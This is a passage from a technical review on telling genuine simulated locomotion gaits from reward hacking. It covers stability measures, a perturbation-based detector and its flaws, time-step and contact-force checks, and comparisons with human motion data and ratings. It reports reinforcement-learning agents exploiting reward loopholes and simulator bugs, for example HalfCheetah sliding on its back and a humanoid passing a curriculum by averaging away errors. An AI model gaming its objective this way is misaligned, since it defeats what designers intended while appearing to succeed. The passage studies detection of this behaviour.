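Hof, Gazendam and Sinke (2005), in *The condition for dynamic stability*, adapted the rule for standing balance to moving bodies. A motionless body stays up if its center of mass is above its base of support. For a moving body, they replace the center of mass with a point farther along in the direction of travel, the extrapolated center of mass:

XCoM = x + v/ω, where ω = √(g/l).

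Here x and v are the position and velocity of the center of mass, g is gravitational acceleration and l is the length of the leg, modeled as an upside-down pendulum. The margin of stability is the distance from this point to the edge of the base of support, positive if the point is inside the base and negative if it is outside.

A rule that favored large margins of stability could score a slide above a run. Suppose a biped with 1-meter legs runs at 3 m/s. Its extrapolated center of mass is 96 centimeters ahead of its actual one, so if its toes reach only 20 centimeters ahead, its margin is −76 centimeters. Suppose a HalfCheetah slides on its back at the same speed, with its center of mass 10 centimeters above the floor and its torso reaching 50 centimeters ahead. Its extrapolated center of mass is only 30 centimeters ahead, so its margin is +20 centimeters.

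The runner's negative margin means only that it has to take another step, as it does throughout normal running. Reimann and Bruijn (2024), in *The condition for dynamic stability in humans walking with feedback control*, describe a similar problem in people. Those with Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy fall more often but tend to walk with larger margins. Reimann and Bruijn attribute this mainly to the fact that the measure leaves out how the nervous system controls the next step.

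### Floquet multipliers

For a repeating gait, a researcher can measure whether small errors grow or shrink from one stride to the next:

1. Choose a moment in the stride, such as the landing of the right foot, and record the body's state there, leaving out its forward position.
2. Find the state that recurs at that moment in every stride.
3. Restart the simulation with a small deviation from that state, and record the deviation one stride later. Repeat this for each state variable.
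4. Combine the results into a matrix J, so that the next deviation is J times the current one. The eigenvalues of J are the Floquet multipliers.

If every multiplier is smaller than 1 in absolute value, small deviations die out. In Reimann and Bruijn's model, the walker places each foot based on the position and velocity of its center of mass halfway through the previous step. Their example settings give multipliers of about 0.86 and −0.79 per step, so errors shrink by at least half within about five steps. If the walker instead placed each foot a fixed distance ahead of the last, the larger multiplier would be about 4.8, and a 1-centimeter error could grow to more than a meter in three steps.

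This is easier to measure in a simulator than in people, because a researcher can restart the body from exactly the same state. But researchers dispute its meaning. Riva, Bisi and Stagni (2013), in *Influence of Input Parameters on Dynamic Orbital Stability of Walking*, note that researchers have no commonly accepted way to quantify the stability of locomotion. *Lower Local Dynamic Stability and Invariable Orbital Stability* cites evidence that the multipliers barely change with walking speed and have little relation to the risk of falling.

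Even an undisputed multiplier would do little to expose exploits, because it measures how reliably a movement repeats. A HalfCheetah that has learned to scoot on its back may repeat that movement very reliably.

### Recovery from pushes

Floquet multipliers apply only to small deviations, so they can't predict whether a body will fall after a hard push. Koolen (2011), in *Capturability-Based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion*, instead counts the steps a body needs to stop without falling. A state is N-step capturable if the body can stop from it in N steps or fewer. The calculation starts with the states from which the body can stop without stepping, then repeatedly adds the states from which one step leads to a state already included.

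Researchers have to define a fall before they can test stability with pushes. In Koolen's example, a person crossing a pond on stepping stones may steady themselves with a hand on a nearby tree but may not land in the water. A researcher would need a similar list of acceptable and unacceptable contacts for HalfCheetah. A push test can't determine whether the cheetah's back may touch the floor. If that contact is allowed, a cheetah sliding on its back can recover from almost any push. Otherwise, it has already failed before anyone pushes it.

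Capturability also describes what a body could do under the best possible control. Benchmarks never reward policies for stopping, so a fairer test would push the body mid-run and check whether it regains its speed without a forbidden contact. That would measure how sturdy the gait is, which the next test also depends on.

### The perturbation test

Akter and colleagues propose changing the conditions and checking whether the agent still scores well. If its high reward "disappears when physics parameters change slightly", they conclude that the agent was exploiting a simulation bug.

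Their statistic compares two losses. Write J(y) for the score of a behavior y. One set of changes, Tₑ, alters features that an agent might exploit, such as physics parameters or noise in its observations. The other set, T_c, alters features relevant to the goal. The average losses in score and the statistic are

Δₑ = E[J(y) − J(Tₑ(y))], Δ_c = E[J(y) − J(T_c(y))],

G = Δₑ / (Δₑ + Δ_c + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high G counts as a sign of exploitation. The paper describes the changes in detail only for its language model experiments, where Tₑ turns paragraphs into bullet points and T_c paraphrases the content. There the threshold is 0.6. For the MuJoCo bodies, the paper doesn't specify how much to change the physics or what a goal-relevant change would be.

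Suppose a HalfCheetah with a return of 10,000 loses 3,000 points after a friction change and 1,000 after a goal-relevant change. Then G is 0.75, and the test flags it. A cheetah that loses only 30 and 10 points also has a G of 0.75, although its return has hardly changed. The ratio leaves out the size of the loss, which was the reason for suspicion.

Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but this holds only if neither loss is negative. In one of their text examples, the losses are 0.31 and −0.12, so G is about 1.6. Negative losses could easily occur in locomotion too. A cheetah sliding on its back might go faster on a slipperier floor, which would make Δₑ negative and help the slide pass.

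They also prove that a G above the threshold guarantees a minimum gap between the score and the true objective, apart from some error terms. The proof assumes the exploitable changes leave the true objective almost unchanged. This is plausible for bullet points, since the content stays the same. It is much less plausible for friction, because a cheetah runs worse on a slippery floor.

### What the accuracy figures measure

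In the paper's main result, the system achieved 78.4 percent precision (the share of flagged episodes that were hacking) and 81.7 percent recall (the share of hacking episodes it flagged) over 15 environments. On the expert-labeled episodes, these rates correspond to about 375 correct detections and 103 false alarms.

However, the paper's appendix attributes both figures to the six detectors that Shihab and colleagues used in 2025, and it doesn't describe any of them as changing the physics. The figures are therefore not evidence that the perturbation test works on simulated bodies.

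The appendix gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.79 for MuJoCo alone, compared with 0.80 overall. It doesn't report precision and recall separately for the MuJoCo tasks. Detectors trained only on Atari games scored 0.68 on MuJoCo, and those trained only on grid worlds scored 0.66. The detector for exploited bugs transferred poorly, which Akter and colleagues attribute to its reliance on performance limits and bug patterns specific to each environment.

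The language model experiments do measure the perturbation test by itself. It caught 76 percent of cases where a model gained its score through formatting, but only 12 to 18 percent of what the paper calls stable exploits, such as confident false statements, which survive reformatting. Another component caught 67 to 71 percent of the stable exploits by tracking the correlation between the score and human judgments. In locomotion, this method would again require a separate measure of the true objective.

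### Fragile runners and sturdy exploits

The main objection to the perturbation test is that a policy can be fragile without exploiting anything. It may have overfitted to the one friction value and one set of body masses it was trained with.

Ordinary benchmark policies often lose reward when the physics changes. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained policies with OpenAI Gym's standard settings and then tested them with different friction. Their average reward fell significantly, which the paper describes as a failure to generalize. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) varied mass and friction together on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. As conditions moved away from those in training, the comparison methods lost return faster than the paper's own method. Because both papers promote more robust training methods, there is an incentive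 to emphasize the weakness of the standard ones. Still, the basic finding is unsurprising, since training under a single set of physical conditions doesn't reward a policy for coping with others.

This limits how strongly a loss of reward suggests an exploit. Suppose 10 of 100 policies exploit a bug, and 9 of those 10 fail when friction changes. If 40 percent of the other 90 also fail, the test flags 45 policies, and only 9 of them exploit the bug.

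"Slightly" also needs a numerical definition, because a walker could pass one paper's small change and fail another's. *MBDP* (2021) multiplied friction and torso mass by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) used factors of 0.7 and 1.3 for Hopper's friction, assigned to different parts of the body and the floor. In *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026), even the "small gap" for Hopper lowers gravity by 10 percent and floor friction by 20 percent and lengthens the torso by 20 percent. A small gap for Walker2d in the same paper raises foot friction by 50 percent.

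One way to distinguish overfitting from exploitation is to let the policy adapt. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) moved HalfCheetah policies from the DART simulator to MuJoCo and added a 50-millisecond delay, which is as long as one action in Gymnasium's HalfCheetah. The method trained a family of policies under varied physics, then used trials in the new simulator to choose among them. It outperformed a single policy trained to be robust. A researcher could similarly give a policy with a suspect gait some further training under the changed physics. If the same gait recovers its speed, it probably slowed down because the original training was too narrow.

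The opposite error, missing an exploit, is harder to fix. Karl Sims's towers would fall over on almost any floor, and a HalfCheetah that slides on its back can keep sliding if friction rises by 20 percent. Both behaviors exploit loopholes in the reward, so they don't depend on a particular physics error. Training under varied physics could make such exploits more robust.

### Changing the time step

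Friction and mass are properties of the simulated world, while the time step is a setting of the calculation. Shortening the time step usually makes the calculation more accurate and leaves the world the same. Losing speed at a shorter time step is therefore much better evidence that a gait relies on false physics than losing speed when friction changes.

The twitching body part in the earlier example swings ten times a second. Euler's method adds 39 percent to its energy in each step of 0.01 seconds. With steps of 0.001 seconds, it adds only about 4 percent over the same 0.01 seconds. For HalfCheetah, a researcher could replace the five physics steps per action with 50 steps a tenth as long, so that the policy still acts every 0.05 seconds.

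A sound but barely stable gait might also fail with a smaller time step, because the change slightly alters the body's path. To check for this, the researcher can keep the original time step and apply random pushes that alter the path by about as much. If the gait withstands the pushes but fails with the smaller time step, numerical error is the likely explanation.

### Checking the contact forces

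A researcher can also look for false physics without changing anything. *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots* applies Newton's law to the whole body to show that only gravity and contact forces can accelerate the center of mass. The center of mass must therefore keep a constant horizontal speed when no part of the body touches anything. Checking for this would expose a simulator that let agents push themselves through the air, as in the hide-and-seek experiment, and an energy check would miss that flaw.

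The same chapter describes how a simulator can represent the ground as a stiff, damped spring. A foot sinks in slightly, and the ground pushes back with

f = −Kp − Λṗ,

where p is the foot's height above the surface (negative when it has sunk in), ṗ is its vertical speed, K is stiffness and Λ is damping. Two problems follow from the formula:

- The foot has to penetrate the ground to get any support. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter, a 14 kg cheetah standing still on one foot sinks 1.4 centimeters. Much deeper penetration is a warning sign, because the simulator may then throw the foot back out, as it did with Cheney's soft robots.
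- The ground can pull. If damping is 100 newton-seconds per meter and a foot 1 centimeter deep rises at 2 m/s, the formula gives −100 newtons. A simulator has to set such values to zero, or a body could use the floor as glue.

Foot slip is harder to judge. Under the usual friction law, a planted foot can resist a sideways force of up to μ times the upward force, where μ is the friction coefficient. If the sideways force exceeds this limit, the foot slides, and friction continues to oppose the motion with a force equal to the limit. Sliding with less resistance than this indicates false physics, while sliding with the correct resistance is just skating, which the chapter considers an interesting option for robots.

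### Motors and impacts

A gait can obey the laws of motion and still be impossible for any machine an engineer could build at that size. Electric motors lose torque as they turn faster. A common approximation is

τ_max = τ_stall × (1 − |q̇| / q̇_max),

where τ_stall is the torque at standstill and q̇_max is the speed at which no torque is left. HalfCheetah's back thigh motor can produce 120 newton meters at any speed. A real motor with the same stall torque and a top speed of 20 radians per second could produce only 60 at 10 radians per second. The simulated motor would deliver 1,200 watts at that speed and the real one 600.

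A joint speed limit alone can miss vibration. In the smoothness comparison, the slow and vibrating walkers had the same peak hip speed, 4.7 radians per second. But the vibrating leg accelerated eight times as hard, so with the same inertia it would need about eight times the torque. A torque limit could therefore distinguish the two.

Hard impacts can break a robot even if its motors are strong enough. Opryshko and colleagues' modified Ant received its bonus when total contact force exceeded 400. If that figure is in newtons, it is about 45 times the Ant's weight, compared with roughly twice body weight for the springy running leg in the earlier example. Checking contact force against a hardware limit would have exposed the hack even to someone who didn't know about the bonus.

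The robot studies of energy use give some support for such limits, but most of it is engineers' judgment that a gait would be unsafe on hardware. The most direct evidence comes from simulation, where Kordos and colleagues removed the Go2 robot's motor and posture limits and it then exploited the simulator.

Hardware limits are harder to justify for the benchmarks because nobody has built a HalfCheetah with known motors. A researcher has to make up the motor's limits, and strict enough limits would rule out any fast gait, including a good gallop. It would also be unfair to call a policy exploitative for using torque that the benchmark allows, unless the task description requires movement that a real robot could perform.

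### Which kinds of exploit the checks can identify

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment has too few constraints, but call the boundary fuzzy. The checks in this section mainly find problems with the environment. The table shows how each check applies to simulator exploits and loophole gaits, and which acceptable gaits it might reject.

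| Check | Simulator exploit | Loophole gait | Acceptable gait that may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero moment point, margin of stability | no | no, and a slide may score better than a run | almost any run |
| Floquet multipliers | no | no | an irregular run |
| Recovery from pushes | no | only if the definition of a fall already excludes it | a fast run with little balance to spare |
| Changed friction or mass | sometimes, but overfitting looks the same | rarely | a narrowly trained run |
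| Shorter time step | yes, if it depends on numerical error | no | a run close to losing its balance |
| Momentum and contact forces | yes, if the false force appears in the records | no | none, if the records are complete |
| Motor and impact limits | some | only by coincidence | a powerful run, if the chosen motor is weak |

These checks can help show that an unfamiliar gait is not an exploit, but none of them can show that it is one. If a humanoid that flails its arms keeps its speed with a shorter time step, recovers from pushes and stays within reasonable motor limits, its gait is probably physically sound. Anyone who still objects to the flailing would have to show that the designer wanted the arms to move differently.

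## Can human motion data or human judges supply the standard?

People who object to flailing arms are usually comparing the simulated body with a person. A researcher can make that comparison by measuring the gait against recordings of human movement, or by asking people to judge it without telling them its score. Clinicians have long used the first method to measure how much a patient's walk differs from a healthy one.

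### The clinical gait scores

A gait laboratory films markers on a patient's body and works out nine angles for each leg. Three describe the pelvis, three the hip, and one each the knee, the ankle and the direction the foot points. Schwartz and Rozumalski (2008), in *The gait deviation index*, reduced these angles to a single number. Herrera-Valenzuela, Sinovas-Alonso and colleagues (2022), in *Derivation of the Gait Deviation Index for Spinal Cord Injury*, describe the calculation:

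1. Record each angle at every 2 percent of the stride. Nine angles at 51 moments give 459 numbers.
2. Collect more than 6,000 strides and use singular value decomposition, a method for finding the main patterns in a large table, to extract "gait features". The first 15 features account for 98 percent of the variation.
3. Describe a new stride by how much of each feature it contains.
4. Measure the distance d between that description and the average for a healthy control group.
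5. Take the logarithm and rescale it.

The result is

GDI = 100 − 10 × (ln d − m) / s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of ln d among the controls. A healthy gait scores about 100, and a score of 75 is 2.5 standard deviations away from the healthy average. The strides came from child patients at the Gillette Children's Specialty Healthcare center between 1994 and 2007, according to Minhas, Sangeux and colleagues (2025), in *The functional gait deviation index*. The controls were also children.

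A year later, Baker, McGinley and colleagues, in *The Gait Profile Score and Movement Analysis Profile*, proposed a score that skips the features. For each angle, they take the root-mean-square difference g, in degrees, between the patient's curve and the average healthy curve, and then combine the nine differences:

GPS = √[(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₉²) / 9]

They tested the score on 407 children who had attended a gait clinic. Able-bodied people typically score 5 to 6 degrees and people with a prosthetic leg 9.2 to 10.7, according to *Investigating compensatory adjustments induced by rhythmic auditory stimulation*. The score also correlates strongly with clinicians' own ratings of how far a gait deviates, according to Cimolin and Galli's review, *Summary measures for clinical gait analysis*.

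### Why the scores don't transfer to HalfCheetah

HalfCheetah moves in one plane, so five of the nine angles don't exist for it. The three joints in its back leg could stand in for a hip, knee and ankle, but there is no healthy population from which to compute the average curves. Averaging the curves of trained HalfCheetah policies instead would make the criterion circular.

The Gait Deviation Index doesn't transfer perfectly even among people. Herrera-Valenzuela and colleagues applied it to 302 strides from patients with spinal cord injuries, and needed 21 features rather than 15 to describe them well. The original index rated these patients as closer to normal than a version built from their own strides did, and the gap was widest for the most impaired. Minhas and colleagues found a similar problem with an index whose features came only from healthy people. It reproduced healthy gaits accurately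 but lost accuracy as Parkinson's disease became more severe. Such an index could also underrate how abnormal a simulated exploit is, because the strangest parts of the movement might match none of its features.

Walker2d is a better candidate. It has a hip, knee and ankle on each side, and its torso angle could replace pelvic tilt. The Gait Profile Score would suit Walker2d better than the older index because the score needs only average curves from people moving at a similar speed.

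The score would still miss some kinds of abnormal movement. It contains no arm angles, so a humanoid that flails its arms while its legs move normally would get a normal score. It rescales every stride to the same duration, so it can't detect a walker that makes normal movements at twice the usual tempo. It also dilutes a fault in a single joint. If all nine angles differ from the healthy average by 5.5 degrees, the score is 5.5. If the knee's difference then grows to 20 degrees, the score rises only to 8.4, which is still better than a typical prosthesis user's.

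### Learning to walk without human recordings

Clinical scores compare people with people. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, compared people with simulated bodies that had learned to walk by trial and error. The bodies had human skeletons and between 18 and 90 muscles. The reward at each step was

r = r_vel − c_effort − c_pain.

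The first term reaches its maximum at 1.2 m/s, a normal walking speed, and stays there at higher speeds. The effort term penalizes muscle activity, abrupt changes in muscle commands and the number of muscles in use. The "pain" term penalizes joints that press against their limits and feet that hit the ground with a force of more than 1.2 times body weight. The researchers added it because a body could otherwise save effort by bending its knees backward and resting on the joint limits.

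Their main measure, the experimental match, is the fraction of the stride in which the simulated hip, knee and ankle angles lie within one standard deviation of the human average.

| Body | Muscles | Simulator | Experimental match |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0918 (moves in one plane) | 18 | Hyfydy | 0.67 |
| H1622 | 22 | Hyfydy | 0.73 |
| H2190 | 90 | Hyfydy | 0.50 |
| MyoLeg | 80 | MuJoCo | 0.43 |

A perfect match would score 1, but most healthy people would score lower. If joint angles are roughly normally distributed across people, a randomly chosen person is within one standard deviation of the mean about 68 percent of the time. By that standard, the two simpler bodies walked about as typically as a real person, but the two complex ones did not.

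The comparison is informative because no term in the reward refers to recorded motion, so any resemblance to people had to come from the objectives, the body and the learning method. But the comparison is only partly independent of human data. The researchers tuned the penalty weights to improve the match with experimental data, and they reported the walking of the most human-like policy saved during ten training runs. The resemblance is still meaningful, because a few weights can't encode a whole walking pattern and the same weights had to work for all four bodies. However, the table shows the best match the researchers found rather than a typical one.

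They also tried rewards based on metabolic energy and on cost of transport. Some of these produced low muscle activity, but the gaits were less human. The journal version, *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (2025), compared the full reward with versions that left out some terms. Removing the pain costs gave the worst match.

The two complex bodies were trained on the same reward, but the MuJoCo body rocked from side to side and lacked the usual double peak in the force under each foot. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that differences between the models matter, such as the elastic tendons that only the Hyfydy bodies have. The MuJoCo benchmark Walker2d has no muscles or tendons, so its gait could differ from human data even if its reward were exactly what the designer wanted.

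### Newer comparisons with human data

Several groups have since trained muscle-driven bodies without motion clips, including Badie, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2025), in *Bioinspired morphology and task curricula for learning locomotion in bipedal muscle-actuated systems*. The experiment most relevant to reward hacking is reported in *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation*, by Park, Ahn and colleagues (2026). They trained two controllers for the 90-muscle body on the same reward for speed, low effort and safe joint angles. One controlled every muscle separately. The other could only activate muscles together in fixed groups, called muscle synergies, which the researchers had estimated from one man's walking.

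They then divided each controller's error by the average difference between people. A ratio of 1 means the simulated walker differs from people about as much as people differ from each other. The controller with separate muscles had 23 ratios above 3, and its worst knee error was 8.56. The synergy controller had 7 ratios above 3 and none above 5.

Yet the controller with separate muscles earned the higher reward. If the true objective is to walk like a person, the reward and that objective rank the two controllers in opposite orders, which meets Skalse and colleagues' condition for a hackable pair. Park and colleagues also chose which policies to analyze by return rather than by resemblance to people, which avoids one weakness of the 2023 study. The synergy controller had some human coordination built in, so its closer match to people is less surprising than the other controller's poor match.

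*Lambda-Hold Control* (Lee, Lee and Ahn, 2026) uses a much simpler reward, which rises exponentially with forward speed and falls if the body drifts sideways. The researchers chose sprinting because they consider its objective uncontroversial, whereas any reward for walking assumes something debatable about what people optimize. Their controller sets the length at which a simulated stretch reflex starts to contract each muscle. The body learned to sprint at up to 4.7 m/s with alternating legs, and the researchers used human data only afterward.

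The simulated runner resembled human runners in some respects but not others. At 2.5 m/s its knee bent to 85 degrees, compared with 93 in people. People's knees bent further at higher speeds, reaching 117 degrees at 4.5 m/s, but the simulated runner's did not. The timing of its muscle activity had an average correlation of 0.42 with recordings from human runners. The correlation was 0.80 or above for the calf muscles but −0.44 for the muscle at the front of the shin.

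Lee and colleagues gave the same reward to four other controllers. Two of them took a step or two and dived to the ground. Another learned a lopsided walk at about 2.6 m/s, leaning far forward. The formula gives about eight times as much reward per step at 4.7 m/s as at 2.6 m/s, so the human-like sprint also earned more reward. The other controllers had failed to learn, although their gaits look like exploits. Irpan suspected the same of the cheetah on its back.

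But human-like running isn't necessarily the best-scoring way to move. Schumacher and colleagues had already trained the 90-muscle body to run at up to 6.49 m/s, apparently with stronger muscles, but its running matched human data less well than its walking did.

### When resemblance becomes the objective

A more direct way to get human movement is to reward it. *Reinforcement Learning*, in the documentation for LocoMuJoCo, a set of locomotion tasks built for imitation, describes the challenge of training without imitation as defining a reward that produces the desired behavior. With imitation, researchers can base much of the reward on a recording.

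*DeepMimic* (2018) rewards a simulated character at each moment for matching the pose and movement in a recorded clip. *AMP* (adversarial motion priors, 2021) doesn't require the character to follow a clip frame by frame. It trains a second network to distinguish short stretches of recorded movement from the character's own, and rewards the character for movement that the network classifies as recorded. Engineers still use this method. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tests an energy-saving method on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, both with and without a motion prior. Only the policies trained without the prior could show whether saving energy makes the robot move more like a person, because the prior itself rewards humanlike movement.

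Once a policy has trained on recordings, resemblance to them measures how well training worked. Like a high return, it can't also test whether the policy moves as intended. Leaving out the recordings doesn't always make resemblance to human motion an independent test, because researchers can write human features into the reward by hand. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (Peng, Bao and Zhou, 2025) used no motion capture but rewarded straight knees during stance and arms that swing in time with the legs. Finding those features in the trained robot would be weak evidence that they arise naturally.

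Researchers can still test properties that the training didn't reward. Park and colleagues point out that copying joint angles leaves the forces and muscle activity largely undetermined. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026) therefore compares its imitation-trained bodies with separate human recordings of joint angles, joint forces, ground forces and muscle activity. The joint angles are the least informative part of that comparison because the bodies were trained to match human poses.

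A robot's gait can look human but differ measurably from human walking. In *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a G1 robot with 22 people walking on a treadmill at the same 28 speeds, from 0.5 to 1.85 m/s. The robot was using its manufacturer's controller, which combines reinforcement and imitation learning. It looked human and its knee angles followed a similar pattern, but its knee torque and power were much higher. At low speeds, a peak that is typical of the human ankle shrank or vanished. These differences don't make the robot's gait an exploit, because its legs and motors differ from a person's legs and muscles.

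A motion recording loses its value as a test only for policies trained on it. Training a Walker2d policy on Gymnasium's reward involves no human running data, so that data remains an independent comparison. Lee and colleagues used data from running at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 m/s, and trained Walker2d policies often move at similar speeds.

### How people rate movement

Researchers who study how people perceive movement usually ask them to rate clips on a numerical scale, choose between pairs of clips, or fill in Godspeed, a standard questionnaire about robots. *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes these methods and reports that individuals differ substantially in what they perceive. Ordinary viewers may therefore not agree as closely as Shihab and colleagues' three experts did.

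Hafner, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies*, ran one of the few rating studies of simulated four-legged gaits. They developed four ways of moving the flexible spine of a simulated robot. Fifty people watched videos of the robot walking, trotting and turning, and rated two of the four strategies more natural than a rigid spine. The strategy based on recordings of real dogs was not one of those two, and none of the four saved energy. Judging this robot by human ratings, animal data or energy use would therefore lead to different conclusions, although dog movements may look wrong on a robot that isn't built like a dog.

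Hafner and colleagues chose dogs partly because most participants had met some, which makes the participants' opinions about natural dog movement more credible. HalfCheetah lacks this advantage, because a rater would have to decide whether to compare it with a cheetah, a two-legged animal or nothing at all.

A body's appearance can also bias ratings of its movement. In *Reality Check* (2026), participants rated how human-like computer-generated gestures were on different avatars. Motion affected the ratings far more than the avatar did, but the avatar changed how much differences in motion affected them. Comparing a bare MuJoCo figure with a detailed human model would therefore be unfair, even if raters were told to ignore appearance.

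Controller names can also bias raters. *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025) compared a manufacturer's controller with one trained by reinforcement learning, and called them only "first" and "second" in front of participants. A reward hacking study would also need to hide the return from raters, who may look for something wrong if they know the score is suspiciously high.

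### Automatic scores trained on ratings

People can't watch every training run, so some researchers have trained models to predict human judgments. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) introduced MotionCritic, a model trained on people's choices between computer-generated human motions. The paper reports that MotionCritic generalizes well to motions from a generator it hadn't seen.

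Later results are less encouraging. *PP-Motion* (2025) found that MotionCritic agreed with human choices 85 percent of the time on one generator's motions, but only 68 percent on another's. Guessing would give 50 percent, so MotionCritic lost about half of its advantage over chance when the generator changed. Switching to a HalfCheetah or an Ant would be a much bigger change, since MotionCritic learned only from human figures.

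In the same paper, the correlation between MotionCritic's scores and a measure of physical realism was 0.33 for the first generator and 0.15 for the second. A score learned from human preferences is therefore a poor guide to whether motion obeys physics. It could fail to penalize a simulator exploit that looks smooth, and the human judges it was trained on might miss the exploit too.

Researchers have also used MotionCritic's scores to fine-tune a motion generator. This creates the same problem as training on recordings.

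### Does natural mean intended?

One argument for using human judges is that intent is itself a human judgment. Joint angles and energy use are only indirect evidence of what a designer wanted, while a person can look at a gait and say whether it is what they asked for. If that person doesn't know the return or the training method, they can't simply repeat the score.

The main worry is that raters will reward resemblance to people or familiar animals regardless of the task. *PAMoR* (2026) hints that motion can look natural without doing what was intended. Raters watched a G1 perform actions meant to express one of eight emotions. With one existing method, they identified the intended emotion 12.5 percent of the time, which is exactly chance, and rated the motion's naturalness at 3.40 out of 5. With another, they identified the emotion 20.2 percent of the time but rated naturalness slightly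 lower, at 3.25. The difference in naturalness is small, but raters did not find the first method's motion less natural even though they could not identify the emotion better than chance.

This is a problem with the question more than with the judges. Asking whether a HalfCheetah looks natural invites judges to compare it with animals. They don't need that comparison to decide whether it is running on its feet, as a written task description requires. Christiano and colleagues likewise gave their human judges a purpose to apply, as well as their own taste, by instructing them to prefer an upright Ant.

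Blind ratings are the most direct evidence of intent when raters judge a gait against a purpose written down beforehand. Ratings of naturalness are much weaker evidence, unless the designer wanted natural movement. Even with a written purpose, raters may disagree. Gymnasium's Humanoid is supposed to "walk forward as fast as possible", and raters who watched it sprint might split evenly over whether it had done so. Collecting more ratings wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because the fault would be in the task description.

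## How could a study combine these measures without becoming circular again?

A researcher who replaced Singha's return threshold of 110 with a cost-of-transport cutoff of 0.5 would still be choosing a number. The same is true of a limit on joint vibration or a range of duty factors. Such cutoffs are an improvement only if their values come from outside the reward and the policies being judged, and if the study includes a way to detect a wrong value.

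### What outside data can settle

A researcher could limit Walker2d to six strides per second, because even a trotting rat takes fewer. The walker could still get faster by taking longer strides, whereas any gain in speed would bring it closer to a limit on return. Other researchers could check the rat data or argue that a rat is the wrong animal for a body with hips 1.05 m above the ground.

Even with these data, researchers must choose which measurements to base a cutoff on and how wide to make the acceptable range. The Go2's cost of transport was much higher on hardware than in simulation, so a cutoff based on one figure might not suit the other. If the range covers the middle 95 percent of healthy people, one healthy person in 20 counts as abnormal. A wider range accepts more sound gaits but also more exploits. Someone screening policies before running them on an expensive robot might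 prefer a narrow range, while someone claiming that a rival algorithm is reward hacking should use a wide one.

No dataset can settle whether leaving the range matters, because that is a decision about intent.

A study can at least report how far each cutoff could move before a label changed. If one walker takes 0.9 strides per second and another vibrates at 12 per second, any limit between those values gives the same labels. Cost of transport works less well because no maximum accepts the A1 robot's bounce and rejects an efficient slide.

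### Adding up several measures

Requiring a policy to pass more measures can cause more sound gaits to be rejected. If six independent measures each accept 95 percent of sound gaits, 26 percent of sound gaits will fail at least one (1 − 0.95⁶). Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a long list of strict tests will still reject some sound gaits.

Averaging the measures has the opposite fault. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid to lift one leg. The training program made the task harder whenever the robot's error, averaged over joints and time, was below 0.25 radians. If one of ten joints is wrong for 30 percent of the movement and the others are perfect, the average reaches 0.25 only when that joint misses by

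10 × 0.25 / 0.3 ≈ 8.3 radians,

which is more than a full turn. In the actual run, the lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees while the average error stayed at 0.06 to 0.07 radians. The program raised the difficulty seven times and never refused, although the robot was keeping both feet on the ground.

Bora recommends using the largest error instead and checking the outcome directly, in this case whether the lifted foot carries almost no weight. For a gait study, that suggests basing the verdict on a few measures tied to the stated purpose and reporting the others separately as description.

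### When the measure is already in the reward

Gymnasium's rewards contain few gait terms, so most gait measures start out independent of the reward. Code for training physical robots includes more of these terms. For example, *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide to the LeggedGym-Ex package, includes the ones in this table.

| Reward term | Effect during training | Measure it compromises |
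|---|---|---|
| Feet air time | rewards time in the air beyond 0.3 s when a foot lands | duty factor, stride frequency |
| Action rate | penalizes squared changes between actions | oscillation of actions |
| Torque | penalizes squared torques | cost of transport, in part |
| Energy efficiency | rewards forward speed divided by power | cost of transport |
| Gait symmetry | penalizes differences between left and right joints | symmetry index |

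A reward term that divides speed by power equals 1/(Mg × COT), apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. A low cost of transport (COT) in a robot trained on this term therefore only restates a high reward. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) trains a Go2 with further terms for joint acceleration and foot clearance, so the robot's joint accelerations can't serve as independent evidence of smooth movement either.

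Some researchers deliberately train on a gait measure. *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition* (2020) builds a reward from the fraction of each cycle that a foot spends in swing and the delay between the two feet. A delay of half a cycle produces a walk, and a delay of zero produces a hop. In *Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues add an energy target to the reward of a one-legged hopping robot with four rotors, to counter what they call energy-inefficient reward hacking. The robot used 82 percent less energy than it would by hovering.

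A study should print the formulas for its reward terms, because terms with the same name can encourage different behavior. LeggedGym-Ex's air-time term favors long steps, while the one in *SSR* (2026), which trains a humanoid, penalizes any time in the air beyond 0.4 seconds.

Leaving a measure out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it is independent of the reward. Fu and colleagues trained the A1 robot with an energy penalty but no penalties on torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed or action size. All five still fell during training because they are closely correlated with energy use. Low foot slip in that robot is therefore weak extra evidence of a good gait. A researcher can check for this overlap by testing whether foot slip still differs between policies with similar energy use.

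### Gait terms that led to new gaits

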